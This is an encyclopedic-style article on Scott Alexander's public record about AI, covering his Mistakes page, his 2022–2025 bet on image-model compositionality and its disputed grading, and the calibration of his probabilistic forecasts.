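# Scott Alexander's Record on AI: Retractions, Bets and Forecasts

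## The Mistakes page and its entries on AI

Scott Alexander is the pen name of Scott Alexander Siskind, an American psychiatrist and essayist. He started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and replaced it in 2021 with Astral Codex Ten, a Substack newsletter. He came out of LessWrong, the forum on reasoning and AI risk that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, and has continued to write regularly about AI, as well as medicine, politics and social science. His views on AI reach readers well beyond that forum. In April 2025 he and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress. A commenter on *Mo Putera's Shortform*, a running thread of notes on LessWrong, wrote that the US Vice President "literally reads his blog sometimes". Alexander also has determined opponents. Miniver's hostile blog post *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* (2024)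 warns readers not to trust him "as a source or a commentator" and calls his air of intellectual seriousness "a thin façade".

Alexander records his claims about AI in several places. He made a three-year public bet on image models, attaches probabilities to forecasts and grades them later, and has published and revised estimates of when general AI will arrive. His Mistakes page is the broadest of these records. It is a public list of his errors on every subject he writes about, and very little of it concerns AI.

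### How the page works

Astral Codex Ten's *Mistakes* is a page where Alexander numbers his errors, newest first. Entry 1 dates from October 2013 and concerns crime rates in Victorian England. He says at the top that the list is "an aid for anyone trying to assess my credibility later". He leaves out small spelling and grammar slips, mistakes in links posts (his round-ups of things he has found online) and failed predictions. He includes an error if he was "fundamentally wrong about a major part of a post" and somebody convinced him of it, which makes him the judge of every case.

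Leaving failed predictions off the Mistakes page is defensible, because a single miss does not prove bad reasoning. Someone who gives 70% to each of a hundred events should expect to be wrong about thirty of them. Alexander also scores his forecasts in separate posts. Econlib (2017), an economics blog, praised those posts for plotting his stated probabilities against how often the events happened, though one reader commented that he seemed to be learning to make fewer predictions. For AI, though, the exclusion removes a great deal from the page, because so much writing about AI concerns the future.

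A failed forecast does not by itself qualify for Alexander's Mistakes page, but an error in grading one does. In entry 35, from April 2021, he corrected his grading of his predictions about Donald Trump's presidency. He had marked a prediction on hate crimes as true using figures for only one category of incident, and the full figures showed it was false. He changed another, on race relations, from true to indeterminate because one of the relevant years had no data and he had filled the gap with an average.

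In the first four entries, Alexander also noted how each correction affected his conclusion. Correcting the Victorian crime error reversed his conclusion, correcting an error about an education experiment weakened it, and correcting an error about college and critical thinking strengthened it. In the remaining case he had only asked a question, so there was no conclusion to change. This is perhaps the most useful information an entry can give a reader who is judging his credibility. He stopped using the fixed formula after entry 4, and only some later entries include this information.

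Alexander applies his rule loosely. Entry 54 concerns fluvoxamine, an antidepressant that some doctors hoped would treat COVID. He had put the odds that it worked at 60-40 and argued that this was enough for doctors to prescribe it. Later studies found that it did not work. He listed the episode even though he wrote that it "wasn't exactly a mistake", since a 60% judgement can be reasonable and still turn out false. Entry 19 concerns his prediction that rebellious young people would drift to the right as liberalism became mainstream. In December 2017 he wished he had also foreseen how many would move to the socialist left. Entries 5, 6 and 44 correct links posts, which the rule excludes by name. He said he included entry 5 because the popular economics blog Marginal Revolution had repeated his wrong figure for deaths from the painkiller OxyContin. Entry 41 is a jibe at the politician Elizabeth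 Warren, written as a correction.

Alexander has also withdrawn a retraction. In June 2022, in entry 47, he apologised to Michael Shellenberger, then a candidate for governor of California, for describing him as opposing suboxone, a treatment for opioid addiction, and favouring sweeping institutionalisation of the mentally ill. Shellenberger rejected both descriptions. A year later Alexander read Shellenberger's book *San Fransicko*, decided that his first account had been right, and added that "it was a mistake to categorize it as a mistake". The entry kept its number. The length of the list is a poor measure of how often he has been wrong, because it includes at least one thing he now thinks he got right and several that his own rule would have excluded.

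### The entries that touch AI

Entry 16, from October 2017, comes closest to withdrawing a claim about the future of AI. It concerns Alexander's review of *The Age of Em*, a 2016 book by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson supposes that engineers will one day scan individual human brains in fine detail, combine the scans with models of how each type of brain cell behaves, and run the result on computers. Each emulated mind, or "em", would think and work much like the original person, but its owners could copy it at will and run it faster on faster hardware. Hanson expects ems to arrive before programmers can write an equally capable AI from scratch, and most of the book describes the economy and society that would follow.

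The scheme needs the scanners, the cell models and enough cheap computing power. Moore's Law concerns the last of these. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the pace to every two years. The term has since also come to mean the general tendency of computing to become cheaper and more powerful at a steady exponential rate. Alexander had written in the review that one could calculate the state of hardware in fifty years by assuming that the law held. He withdrew this in entry 16, writing that the law no longer seemed to hold, or was at least on the verge of failing, and that the calculation "would have been very wrong".

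The following arithmetic illustrates the size of the error, though Alexander gave no figures in the entry. If capacity doubles every *d* years, after *T* years it has grown by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*). Doubling every two years for fifty years makes 25 doublings, or growth of about 34 million times. Doubling every three years makes between 16 and 17 doublings, or about 100,000 times. The extra year per doubling reduces the final figure by a factor of more than 300. Over ten years, the same slowdown reduces it by a factor of only about three (from 32 times to 10). If doubling every two years stopped for good after two decades, hardware would stay at roughly a thousand times its starting level.

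The error seems less serious for predicting when computing power will reach a given level. Suppose, again for illustration, that brain emulation needed a million times more computing power than the same money buys now. That is about twenty doublings, which take forty years at the faster pace and sixty at the slower. A reader of the review who trusted Moore's Law would have vastly overestimated the hardware of the 2060s, but would have predicted the first em only about twenty years too early. Alexander did not say in the entry which kind of conclusion he had drawn from the calculation, or whether the correction changed his opinion of Hanson's scenario.

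More than eight years later, in February 2026, Alexander still treated Moore's Law as holding. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that "we seem on track to get AGI before Moore's Law breaks down". AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do nearly all human knowledge work. He was defending Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of advanced AI from trends in computing power, against the blogger Nostalgebraist, who had objected that the whole model amounted to the assumption that Moore's Law would continue indefinitely. Alexander answered that the law was one background assumption among many, comparable to assuming that no meteor strikes the Earth first.

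The two statements are hard to reconcile, because if Moore's Law had ended or was about to end in 2017, it should have broken down before 2026. Part of the difference is probably in what he meant by the term. In the later post he grouped Moore's Law with economies of scale and other factors that lower the price of computation for AI, and prices can keep falling after the classic doubling of components has slowed. A fifty-year extrapolation also needs the trend to last for decades, while someone who expects AGI fairly soon needs it to last only a few more years. The later remark therefore doesn't undermine the main lesson of entry 16, that nobody should trust an exponential trend extrapolated over half a century, but it does make his suggestion that the trend had perhaps already ended look premature.

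Entry 12, from April 2017, has AI in its title, but it corrects a point about one man's charitable donations and doesn't affect the dispute over AI risk. As an April Fools' joke, Alexander had published "G.K. Chesterton On AI Risk", written in the voice of the English essayist, who died in 1936. The joke targeted a piece by Maciej Ceglowski, a web developer and critic of AI-risk arguments, who had accused singularitarians (people who expect machine intelligence to transform the world) of caring too little about the poor. Alexander's Chesterton promised to eat his hat if Ceglowski gave as much to charity as the people he was criticising. Ceglowski replied that he did give a lot, including $15,000 in the previous year. Alexander wrote that he felt "honor-bound" to eat his hat, and he posted a video on Twitter of himself doing it.

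In entry 51, from October 2022, Alexander withdrew his claim that he had already won the bet on image models, after a larger survey of people who compared the pictures with their prompts contradicted it. Like entry 35, this entry corrects his judgement of a result, not the forecast itself.

Two more entries cover related topics but don't correct any claim about AI. In entry 30, from 2019, Alexander gave up his 2014 argument that technological progress had not slowed since 1970. He credited research summarised by the economist Tyler Cowen, and called his old post wrong "despite its confidence and snark". The general pace of technology matters to forecasts about AI. Entry 57 concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and counts AI risk among its causes. Alexander had written that he was unsure whether the movement's failures, chiefly the fraud of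 its donor Sam Bankman-Fried, cancelled out the saving of even one life. A friend persuaded him that this was an unfair exaggeration, given the $5 billion to $10 billion destroyed and the harm to public trust.

On 23 November 2025 the list on Astral Codex Ten ended at entry 57, dated 4 December 2023. It has 56 real entries, because number 7 is a placeholder that Alexander added in 2021 after noticing he had skipped it. Three entries, about 5%, involve AI. Ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that some people promoted against COVID, also has three. Excluding the joke about Ceglowski's donations leaves two on AI. Entry 16 is the only entry in which Alexander took back reasoning about what future technology would make possible.

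The Mistakes page has few entries on AI partly because it excludes failed forecasts, but a writer can also be wrong about AI without making a forecast. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, keeps his own mistakes list, which he says was inspired by Alexander's. Turner spent thousands of hours proving theorems about systems that learn by reward, and later concluded that he had been wrong to assume such systems would come to pursue reward itself. Alexander's list has no retraction of a conceptual error like this about AI. That may be because he has made few such errors, or because nobody has yet convinced him of one.

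He may also have stopped updating the page. He added between three and ten entries a year from 2017 to 2023, then none for almost two years, a period that includes the publication of AI 2027. It seems less likely that he suddenly stopped making mistakes after a decade of steady corrections.

### Criticism of the page as a record

Some readers value the page as a sign of good faith. Putera named Alexander, Dan Luu, Gwern and the blog Nintil's author among the few online writers he knew of who keep a page of their errors, and said they were also among the thinkers he most respected for testing their reasoning against evidence. A LessWrong commenter replied that he was not convinced that Alexander's page "accurately tracks his mistakes".

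The commenter's case rests on entry 56, the one he knew most about. Alexander had cited a study in which men's genital arousal matched their stated sexual orientation, while women's followed a bisexual pattern regardless of theirs. He had concluded that women's orientation must be more psychological. He withdrew this inference in May 2023 because the blogger Ozy had pointed him to a follow-up study. As Alexander summarised it, women in that study also responded to chimpanzees having sex, so the response could hardly measure attraction. The commenter says this summary is basically wrong, because the women's response to the chimpanzees was very close to their response to nonsexual material and far below their response to sexual material. Putera answered, "Thanks, good example," and Alexander took no part in the exchange.

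One entry out of 56 is not enough to judge the whole page. If the commenter is right, Alexander gave way to a critic too readily and recorded a mistaken correction. He says he had done the same with Shellenberger. This entry does not involve an error left off the list, which is the failing most people would suspect.

Alexander himself provides better evidence that the list is too short. In entry 37 he corrected a post that blamed the US Food and Drug Administration for delaying a fish-oil nutritional product for infants. He revised the delay from about twenty years to about five, and the deaths from thousands to "probably at least a few dozen", but still called the delay outrageous. The journalist Kevin Drum thought he had changed his mind too little. Alexander wrote that many people, including commenters he trusts, believe he made a bigger mistake than he admits, "and I continue to disagree".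 Entry 53 follows Alexandros Marinos's long critique of Alexander's ivermectin post. He conceded one serious error, an unfair and incorrect description of a study he had dismissed as useless, and rejected some of the other charges. The page includes criticisms he rejects only when he chooses to mention them, as he did with Drum's and Marinos's.

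## The bet on image models: a win claimed, withdrawn and later upheld

The bet behind entry 51 grew out of Alexander's plan in 2022 to decorate some windows with stained-glass panels showing the virtues of rationality. A friend let him use DALL-E 2, a new OpenAI program that drew pictures from written descriptions. In *A Guide To Asking Robots To Design Stained Glass Windows* (2022), Alexander found that it could draw Charles Darwin studying finches but made mistakes when a scene combined things that seldom appear together. When he added a moose to a portrait of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who had kept one as a pet, stained glass appeared as an object in the picture instead of being its style. When he changed the moose to a reindeer, Brahe began to look like Santa Claus. When he asked for a woman in a library with a raven holding a key in its mouth, he got libraries with windows but no raven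 holding a key.

The missing skill is compositionality, the ability to combine the parts of a description correctly, so that the raven, not the woman, has the key. DALL-E 2 usually drew the right objects but arranged them in whatever way seemed most plausible. Alexander declined to call this a limit of AI art. He guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of the problem, and expected such failures "to go away with a few months of future research".

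A commenter called Vitor disagreed. He thought that DALL-E failed because it had no internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building an AI with general human abilities. He reminded Alexander of an earlier guess, which Vitor considered naive, about the size of language models, and offered to bet.

In *My Bet* (2022), Alexander explained why he accepted. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had published lists of simple questions that OpenAI's language models got wrong, and Alexander retried them on the newest version of GPT-3. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. Of six that the original GPT-3 had failed, he gave it four and a half. He stressed that this did not refute Marcus, because a chatbot can lose its most obvious faults and still lack real intelligence.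 But he extrapolated from the pattern and expected OpenAI to release a DALL-E 3 "in a year or two" that was much bigger, "otherwise basically no different", and able to solve all of these problems.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus replied that nobody should care much whether a later model could handle the particular sentences he had tested. He cared whether the general weakness remained, and he thought it did. His collaborator Ernest Davis also pointed out that Alexander had tried only questions the older model had failed, so his test could show improvements but not new mistakes.

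### The terms

Alexander first offered to bet on the raven picture alone. Vitor asked for three out of five scenes of similar difficulty, and they settled on these:

- Raven (stained glass): a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder, and a key in the raven's mouth.
- Cat (oil painting): a man in a factory, looking at a cat in a top hat.
- Llama (digital art): a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail.
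- Fox (3D render): an astronaut in space, holding a fox that is wearing lipstick.
- Farmer (pixel art): a farmer inside a cathedral, holding a red basketball.

On 1 June 2025 they would use the best image model available, chosen by Alexander, to generate ten images for each prompt. A prompt passed if at least one of its ten images was "correct in every particular", and Alexander needed three passes to win. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, would settle any disagreement. Surge AI, a company whose workers rate the output of AI models, later gave the stake as $3,000, but it was $100, according to the original terms that Alexander reprinted in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025).

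### The grading

Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022) that Google's Imagen model had already passed three prompts. Surge AI's raters disagreed. Edwin Chen of Surge AI then tested two newer models and published the results in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (2024). The table gives the main results.

| Images from | Model | Grader | Score | Prompts passed |
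|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0/5 | None |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3/5 | Cat, llama, farmer |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1/5 | Cat |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Chen | 2/5 | Cat, farmer |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | Chen | 0/5 | None |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | The user who posted the images | 4/5 | All but raven |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3/5 | Cat, llama, farmer |
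| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing | 5/5 | All |

Google had not opened Imagen to the public in 2022, but an employee got permission to run Alexander's prompts. Imagen would not generate people, so robots replaced every human in the prompts. Alexander also reported two passes for PARTI, another Google model. PARTI drew a third scene correctly in its eleventh image, but only the first ten counted. Google had announced Imagen in May 2022, so he reasoned that a model capable of winning had probably existed before he made the bet.

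Alexander graded Imagen more leniently than DALL-E 2. He failed DALL-E 2 for drawing a farmer in front of a cathedral when the prompt put the farmer inside. But he passed Imagen's picture of a robot with a small hat and not much of a cathedral, which gave him the third pass he needed to claim the win. He argued that a farmer was harder to depict as a robot, which was a reasonable allowance but didn't excuse the cathedral.

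Surge AI tested whether other people saw what Alexander saw in the pictures. It first asked workers who did not know the prompts to guess them from the pictures. In the sample of answers it published, nobody put the bell on the llama's tail or mentioned a farmer or a cathedral, and workers mistook the raven's key for a cane or an umbrella. Ten workers then judged each picture against its prompt. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. They split evenly on the best picture of the llama, because the object at its rear looked like a globe and the robot might have been holding it. They rejected the other three scenes. The fox had no visible lipstick, though Surge AI acknowledged that a sharper copy might show some, and most of the basketballs looked orange.

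Another of Surge AI's tests is more damaging to Alexander's claim of a large advance. Twenty workers compared Imagen's pictures with new ones that DALL-E had made from the same prompts. They preferred Imagen on three scenes and DALL-E on two, and one of Imagen's wins was slight and depended on who they thought should wear the top hat. If Imagen had really gone from no passes to three, the workers should have seen a wider gap. (They were comparing whole sets of pictures, including their style, so this test does not measure exactly what the bet did.)

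Alexander accepted the verdict and retracted his claim in entry 51 on Astral Codex Ten's Mistakes page, adding that he would keep watching AI progress over the next three years. The forecast still had more than two and a half years to run. He still believed Imagen's pictures were some evidence that ordinary progress improves compositionality.

Many forecasters expected him to win soon afterwards. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023, and the site shows a combined estimate of 90% from 85 people. Alexander gives a lower figure, 62%, for prediction markets. The answer was no, and some market users were furious with Chen.

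Chen had generated ten images per prompt with each of two models and asked five workers to rate them. None of Midjourney's fifty pictures passed. DALL-E 3 passed the cat and the farmer, and came very close on the fox. In one picture the fox wore lipstick but seemed to float beside the astronaut. In another the astronaut was holding the fox, but people who described the picture without knowing the prompt saw a tongue or a cherry where the lipstick should have been. If Chen had accepted either picture, Alexander would have won and the forecasters would have been right. DALL-E 3 was not close on the llama or the raven, and in twenty attempts it never put the bell on the llama's tail or the key in the raven's mouth.

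DALL-E 3 was also the model Alexander had named in *My Bet*. It arrived within the year or two he had allowed, but it solved only two of the five scenes, and he had expected it to solve all such problems. His original guess of a few months was further off. He won the bet because its terms were easier to meet than either guess, allowing three years and requiring only three scenes.

Alexander may already have met the bet's terms by December 2024. A user posted pictures from Google's Imagen 3 and counted four passes, with only four images generated per prompt. Alexander counted three because he saw no lipstick on the fox, but three would still have been enough. He tried to reach Chen for a ruling, got no answer, and decided to wait for the deadline.

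On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts through ChatGPT 4o, and it drew all five scenes correctly. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won. His one small doubt was about the colour of the farmer's basketball, but the whole picture had a yellow tint and he was "willing to call the ball 'red'". Even if that picture had failed, Alexander would have had one more pass than he needed.

### What the pass rule measures

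A model did not have to be reliable to win. Suppose that each image has the same chance *r* of being right, independently of the others. A prompt fails only if all ten images are wrong, so it passes with probability

*P* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^10.

Alexander wins if three, four or five prompts pass, which has probability

10*P*³(1 − *P*)² + 5*P*⁴(1 − *P*) + *P*⁵.

A model that gets 10% of its images right (*r* = 10%) passes each prompt about 65% of the time and wins the bet about 77% of the time. It has an even chance of winning when *r* is about 6.7%. If the bet allowed one image per prompt instead of ten, a model with an *r* of 10% would win less than 1% of the time.

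Marcus (2022) had attacked this rule in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, writing that no school pupil gets ten tries at every exam question. He also objected that Alexander had tried several models and celebrated the best, and that five scenes were far too few. He preferred Winoground, a test with 1,600 items by his count, in which a model must match two pictures to two captions that use the same words in a different order. In one pair, for example, one picture shows plants surrounding a lightbulb and the other shows a lightbulb surrounding plants. People scored about 90%, and no model in the original tests did much better than chance.

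The bet's terms allowed Alexander to pick the best model, so choosing Imagen was not cheating. But that choice is a flawed way to measure progress, for the reason Marcus gave. Alexander denied that Google had tricked him, since he had begged for someone to run the prompts, but he agreed that Marcus had made sensible points about how sure anyone could be after five examples.

The bet was harder to win than the calculation suggests because real models do not have the same chance on every prompt. DALL-E 3's pictures passed nine times out of ten for the cat, twice for the farmer and never for the other three scenes. That is 11 correct pictures in 50, or 22%. A model with a 22% chance on every prompt would win about 99% of the time, yet DALL-E 3 lost because Alexander needed three different scenes and it got only two. Ten tries per scene help a model that sometimes gets the scene right, but they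 do little for one that almost never does.

The result for 4o was much stronger than the rule required. According to Alexander, it drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. A model that was right only half the time would do that once in 32 attempts, so the ten tries can't easily explain 4o's success. Alexander wrote that the graders seemed to have been right to reject the earlier models, which had got some scenes right by coincidence.

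### What the win says about compositionality

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but denied that the win showed AI had mastered compositionality in images, as Alexander seemed to want it to. He called Alexander's argument a motte and bailey, in which someone proves a modest claim and then acts as if he had proved a much bolder one. Marcus had stayed out of the bet in 2022 because he thought it was stupid. The prompts were public, so they could have entered the training data, and a company can always prepare extra examples to fix a known problem without solving the general one.

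To show that the general problem remained, Marcus gave 4o a new prompt asking for five characters in a fixed order across a stage: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child with a donkey in its arms, and a doctor holding a bicycle with no wheels. 4o failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. Marcus wrote that he needed less than an hour to find half a dozen clear failures.

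Marcus's complaint about overclaiming is partly fair. In 2022 Alexander had written that he did not want to claim Imagen had fully mastered compositionality. In 2025 he opened by saying that he had bet AI would "master image compositionality" and had won, which invites the reading Marcus objected to. But he also ended by reporting an image that 4o could not get quite right. He had asked for a fox wearing lipstick and reading a newspaper whose headline announced that he had won his bet, with a red basketball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder holding a key in its mouth.

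Memorisation seems unlikely to explain all of 4o's success. Marcus reported that it also correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist held a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. That scene was not part of the bet but was roughly as difficult. Marcus's failed prompt, which had five characters in a fixed order with unusual body parts or burdens, involved more details than any scene in the bet, as did Alexander's fox. These examples are consistent with a model that handled short combinations well in mid-2025 but made mistakes when there were more details, though a handful of pictures cannot establish that.

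Marcus thinks the failures come from limits inherent in large language models. Alexander instead compared 4o to a person who hears a long description once and has to draw it from memory. He admitted that he could not prove this, and that the comparison is awkward because the model can access the prompt the whole time. He expected the problem to go away when models could plan, draw part of a picture, check it against the prompt and continue. He sees no sharp line between matching patterns and understanding, only shallower and deeper patterns.

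The bet could not decide between them, because its terms covered what a model could draw, not how its makers had improved it. Alexander had expected a bigger model with much the same design, but OpenAI had changed the design by 2025. DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 were separate programs that turned random noise into a picture step by step, while 4o's pictures came from the same model that handled the conversation. The result counts against Vitor's view that the problem was AI-complete, at least in the form he agreed to test, but it is weaker evidence that size alone would have been enough.

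Marcus offered Alexander a new bet and predicted that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, about a year from now. He did not say who would judge the pictures, or how many prompts a critic could try before a counterexample no longer counted as easy to find. Similar questions caused problems for the first bet in its third month.

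## AI forecasts with probabilities and how they were graded

A long list of forecasts with probabilities can show whether Alexander tends to be overconfident or underconfident, which a single win-or-lose bet like the image bet can't. He has published such lists since his predictions for 2014. In the list for 2020, for example, he gave Bitcoin a 20% chance of ending the year above $10,000. After the year ended, he marked each forecast true or false and charted the results.

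The chart shows Alexander's calibration, meaning how closely his stated probabilities matched the results. He restates every forecast below 50% as its opposite, so a 10% chance of something happening becomes a 90% chance of it not happening. He then groups the forecasts by probability and calculates the share he got right in each group.

Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. Someone who answers 50% to a hundred random yes-or-no questions will probably look well calibrated and will have told nobody anything. The Brier score also rewards a forecaster for being confident and right. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

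*B* = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An 80% forecast adds 0.04 to the sum if it comes true and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

### The annual lists

Alexander published his counts for two of these years in *2020 Predictions* and *Grading My 2021 Predictions* on Astral Codex Ten. A reader's comment on Econlib reproduces his counts for 2016. The table shows how many forecasts he got right in each group. The Brier scores in the last row are calculated from his counts; he did not publish any himself.

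| Stated probability | 2016 | 2020 | 2021 | Three years together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 of 13 | 2 of 9 | 7 of 13 | 17 of 35 (49%) |
| 60% | 12 of 21 | 8 of 16 | 11 of 22 | 31 of 59 (53%) |
| 70% | 13 of 16 | 15 of 21 | 20 of 26 | 48 of 63 (76%) |
| 80% | 13 of 16 | 14 of 22 | 20 of 23 | 47 of 61 (77%) |
| 90% | 16 of 17 | 16 of 19 | 10 of 11 | 42 of 47 (89%) |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

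He also got all 12 of his 95% and 99% forecasts right in 2016, and all 8 in 2021. The 50% row means little because he could have predicted the opposite of any of those statements with the same confidence. His readers argue every year about whether to count it.

Over the three years together, Alexander's calibration was good, apart from some overconfidence at 60%. His worst year by far was 2020. He blamed most of that year's misses on two errors. He had expected COVID lockdowns to end sooner, and he had not foreseen his dispute with the *New York Times*, whose plan to print his real name led him to take down his blog. Each error made several forecasts wrong. As a half-serious excuse, he said that a forecaster who allows for rare strange years should look slightly underconfident in normal years and very overconfident in strange ones.

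Cold Takes' *Track records for those who have made lots of predictions* lists Alexander among the individuals with good records, though its author wished he would combine all the years in one place. One Econlib reader suspected that he was choosing only questions he already felt sure about. Another had thought he was making fewer predictions, but withdrew the remark after learning that the number had grown from 59 for 2014 to 105 for 2017. Alexander partly dealt with the problem of easy questions in his list for 2018 by dropping near-certainties, such as a 99% chance of no coup in the United States, according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018).

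These results are only weak evidence of how well he forecasts AI. None of his public forecasts for 2020 concerns AI, although he kept some private. Three of the 108 forecasts for 2021 mention the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded to work on AI risk, but they concern where it might move its offices. A person can judge lockdowns, elections and his friends' relationships well over twelve months and still be badly wrong about a new technology over five years or twenty. The errors of 2020 are also a reason for caution, because a forecaster who misjudges the speed of AI progress will probably get many AI questions wrong together.

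The annual lists later became contests for his readers. For 2022, 508 people gave probabilities for 71 questions, spending at most five minutes on each. Alexander finished in the 54th percentile and wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* (2023) that he was "just a forecasting fanboy". An average of everyone's guesses reached the 84th percentile. In the 2023 contest he came 400th of about 3,300, in the 88th percentile. The typical "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record in earlier tournaments, finished in the 70th, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024).

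The gap between his two results shows how much a single year's result depends on luck. Metaculus has run the contest since 2024. When Alexander announced the 2025 results in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026), he named the winners and a bot that came 9th out of 2,975, but gave no score for himself. The *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) includes questions on AI.

### The 2018 forecasts for 2023

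Alexander published his first real set of AI forecasts with probabilities in February 2018, on his blog's fifth anniversary. He had decided that his annual prediction lists were reaching "the limit of their usefulness" because too little changes in a year. He promised to grade the new list on 15 February 2023, in an opening preserved by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast. Within days, Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, published his own probabilities for most of the same statements in Bayesian Investor (2018), so the two sets of forecasts can be compared directly.

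Six of the seven AI forecasts have fairly clear outcomes. The outcomes in this table come from comparing each forecast's wording with public events, and are not Alexander's own grades.

| Statement about 2023 | Alexander | McCluskey | Outcome | Squared gap, Alexander | Squared gap, McCluskey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public can hail a driverless car in one or more US cities | 80% | 80% | True | 0.04 | 0.04 |
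| The same in at least five of the ten largest US cities | 30% | 40% | False | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Self-driving trucks have replaced at least 5% of US truck drivers | 10% | 60% | False | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| An average person can buy a self-driving car for under $100,000 | 30% | 60% | False | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| AI beats a top human player at StarCraft | 70% | 70% | True | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| MIRI still exists | 80% | 90% | True | 0.04 | 0.01 |

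Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, but by early 2023 no comparable service was available in as many as five of the ten largest cities. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (2023) that various self-driving projects were shutting down and that belief that the cars would arrive soon had fallen sharply over the previous year. Tesla sold cars for less than $100,000 with a feature it called Full Self-Driving, but the driver had to supervise it. In Bayesian Investor's *5 Year Predictions* (2023), McCluskey conceded that he had done "much worse than Scott" on the trucks and on cars for sale.

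StarCraft, a game in which players build and command armies in real time, is the most debatable of the six. In December 2018 AlphaStar, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat the professional player Grzegorz Komincz five games to nil. Komincz was a strong professional but not the world champion, and he won a later exhibition game against a version that had to move its view around the map as a human does. In 2019 DeepMind reported that a more restricted version ranked above 99.8% of rated players. Most people would probably say the forecast succeeded, though "a top human player" is vague enough to dispute.

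Alexander's Brier score for the six items is

(0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.04) / 6 = 0.36 / 6 = 0.06.

McCluskey's score is 1.02 / 6 = 0.17. Almost all of the difference between his score and Alexander's comes from the forecasts about trucks and about cars for sale. If a strict judge marked the StarCraft forecast wrong, Alexander's score would rise to about 0.13.

A score of 0.06 is excellent, but six items are far too few to establish skill. All six turned out the way Alexander thought more likely. If his probabilities were exactly right and the items were independent, that would happen about 20% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8), and his expected score would be about 0.17. So he was either somewhat lucky or less confident than he could have been. The items are also not independent, because four of them concern self-driving vehicles. Anyone who expected that technology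 to arrive slowly would have done well on most of the list without knowing anything else about AI.

In the seventh item, Alexander gave a 50% chance that the field of AI risk would feel more widely accepted than in 2018, a 40% chance that it would feel equally accepted, and a 10% chance that it would feel less so. "More" seems the best answer for February 2023, but this is poor evidence of his accuracy because he was both the forecaster and the only judge of how it felt.

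Alexander's forecasts on American politics in the same list were much worse. He gave a 1% chance that the Supreme Court would substantially overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, and the court did so in 2022. That one miss has a squared gap of 0.98, nearly three times the total for all six AI items. McCluskey called Alexander's performance on that part of the list "crappy", but judged that Alexander had done slightly better than him overall.

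A larger weakness of the AI items as a test of foresight is that none of the probabilities concerned language models or image generators. By the grading date, DALL-E 2 and ChatGPT had become the most prominent AI products. However, Alexander had given an 80% chance that he would "totally miss" the most important trend of the five years.

### The forecasts without numbers

He did mention machines that could draw and write, but only in a forecast about how people would react to them. If AI could produce images and even stories on request, he wrote, everyone would agree that this was totally different from real art or storytelling. In February 2023, a reader wrote in *Five More Years*, a thread on the forum The Motte, that nobody had predicted DALL-E or ChatGPT. Another reader replied by quoting Alexander's sentence and concluded that he had "essentially" envisioned them. That reading is generous,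 because Alexander wrote "if" and gave no probability that such programs would exist by 2023.

He made similar forecasts about games and translation. As AI won at more complicated games, people would call its wins a parlour trick with no bearing on real life. If machine translation became outstanding, people would say that language was just a formal system that a computer could master by brute force. These forecasts could hardly fail, since somebody will always say such things and Alexander didn't specify how many people had to. McCluskey forecast more specifically that sceptics of machine translation would concentrate on the silly mistakes that AI still made, and that only a tiny fraction of them would argue about whether translation was a good test of understanding. Marcus's lists of failed prompts fit this description fairly well, although he was writing about language models in general.

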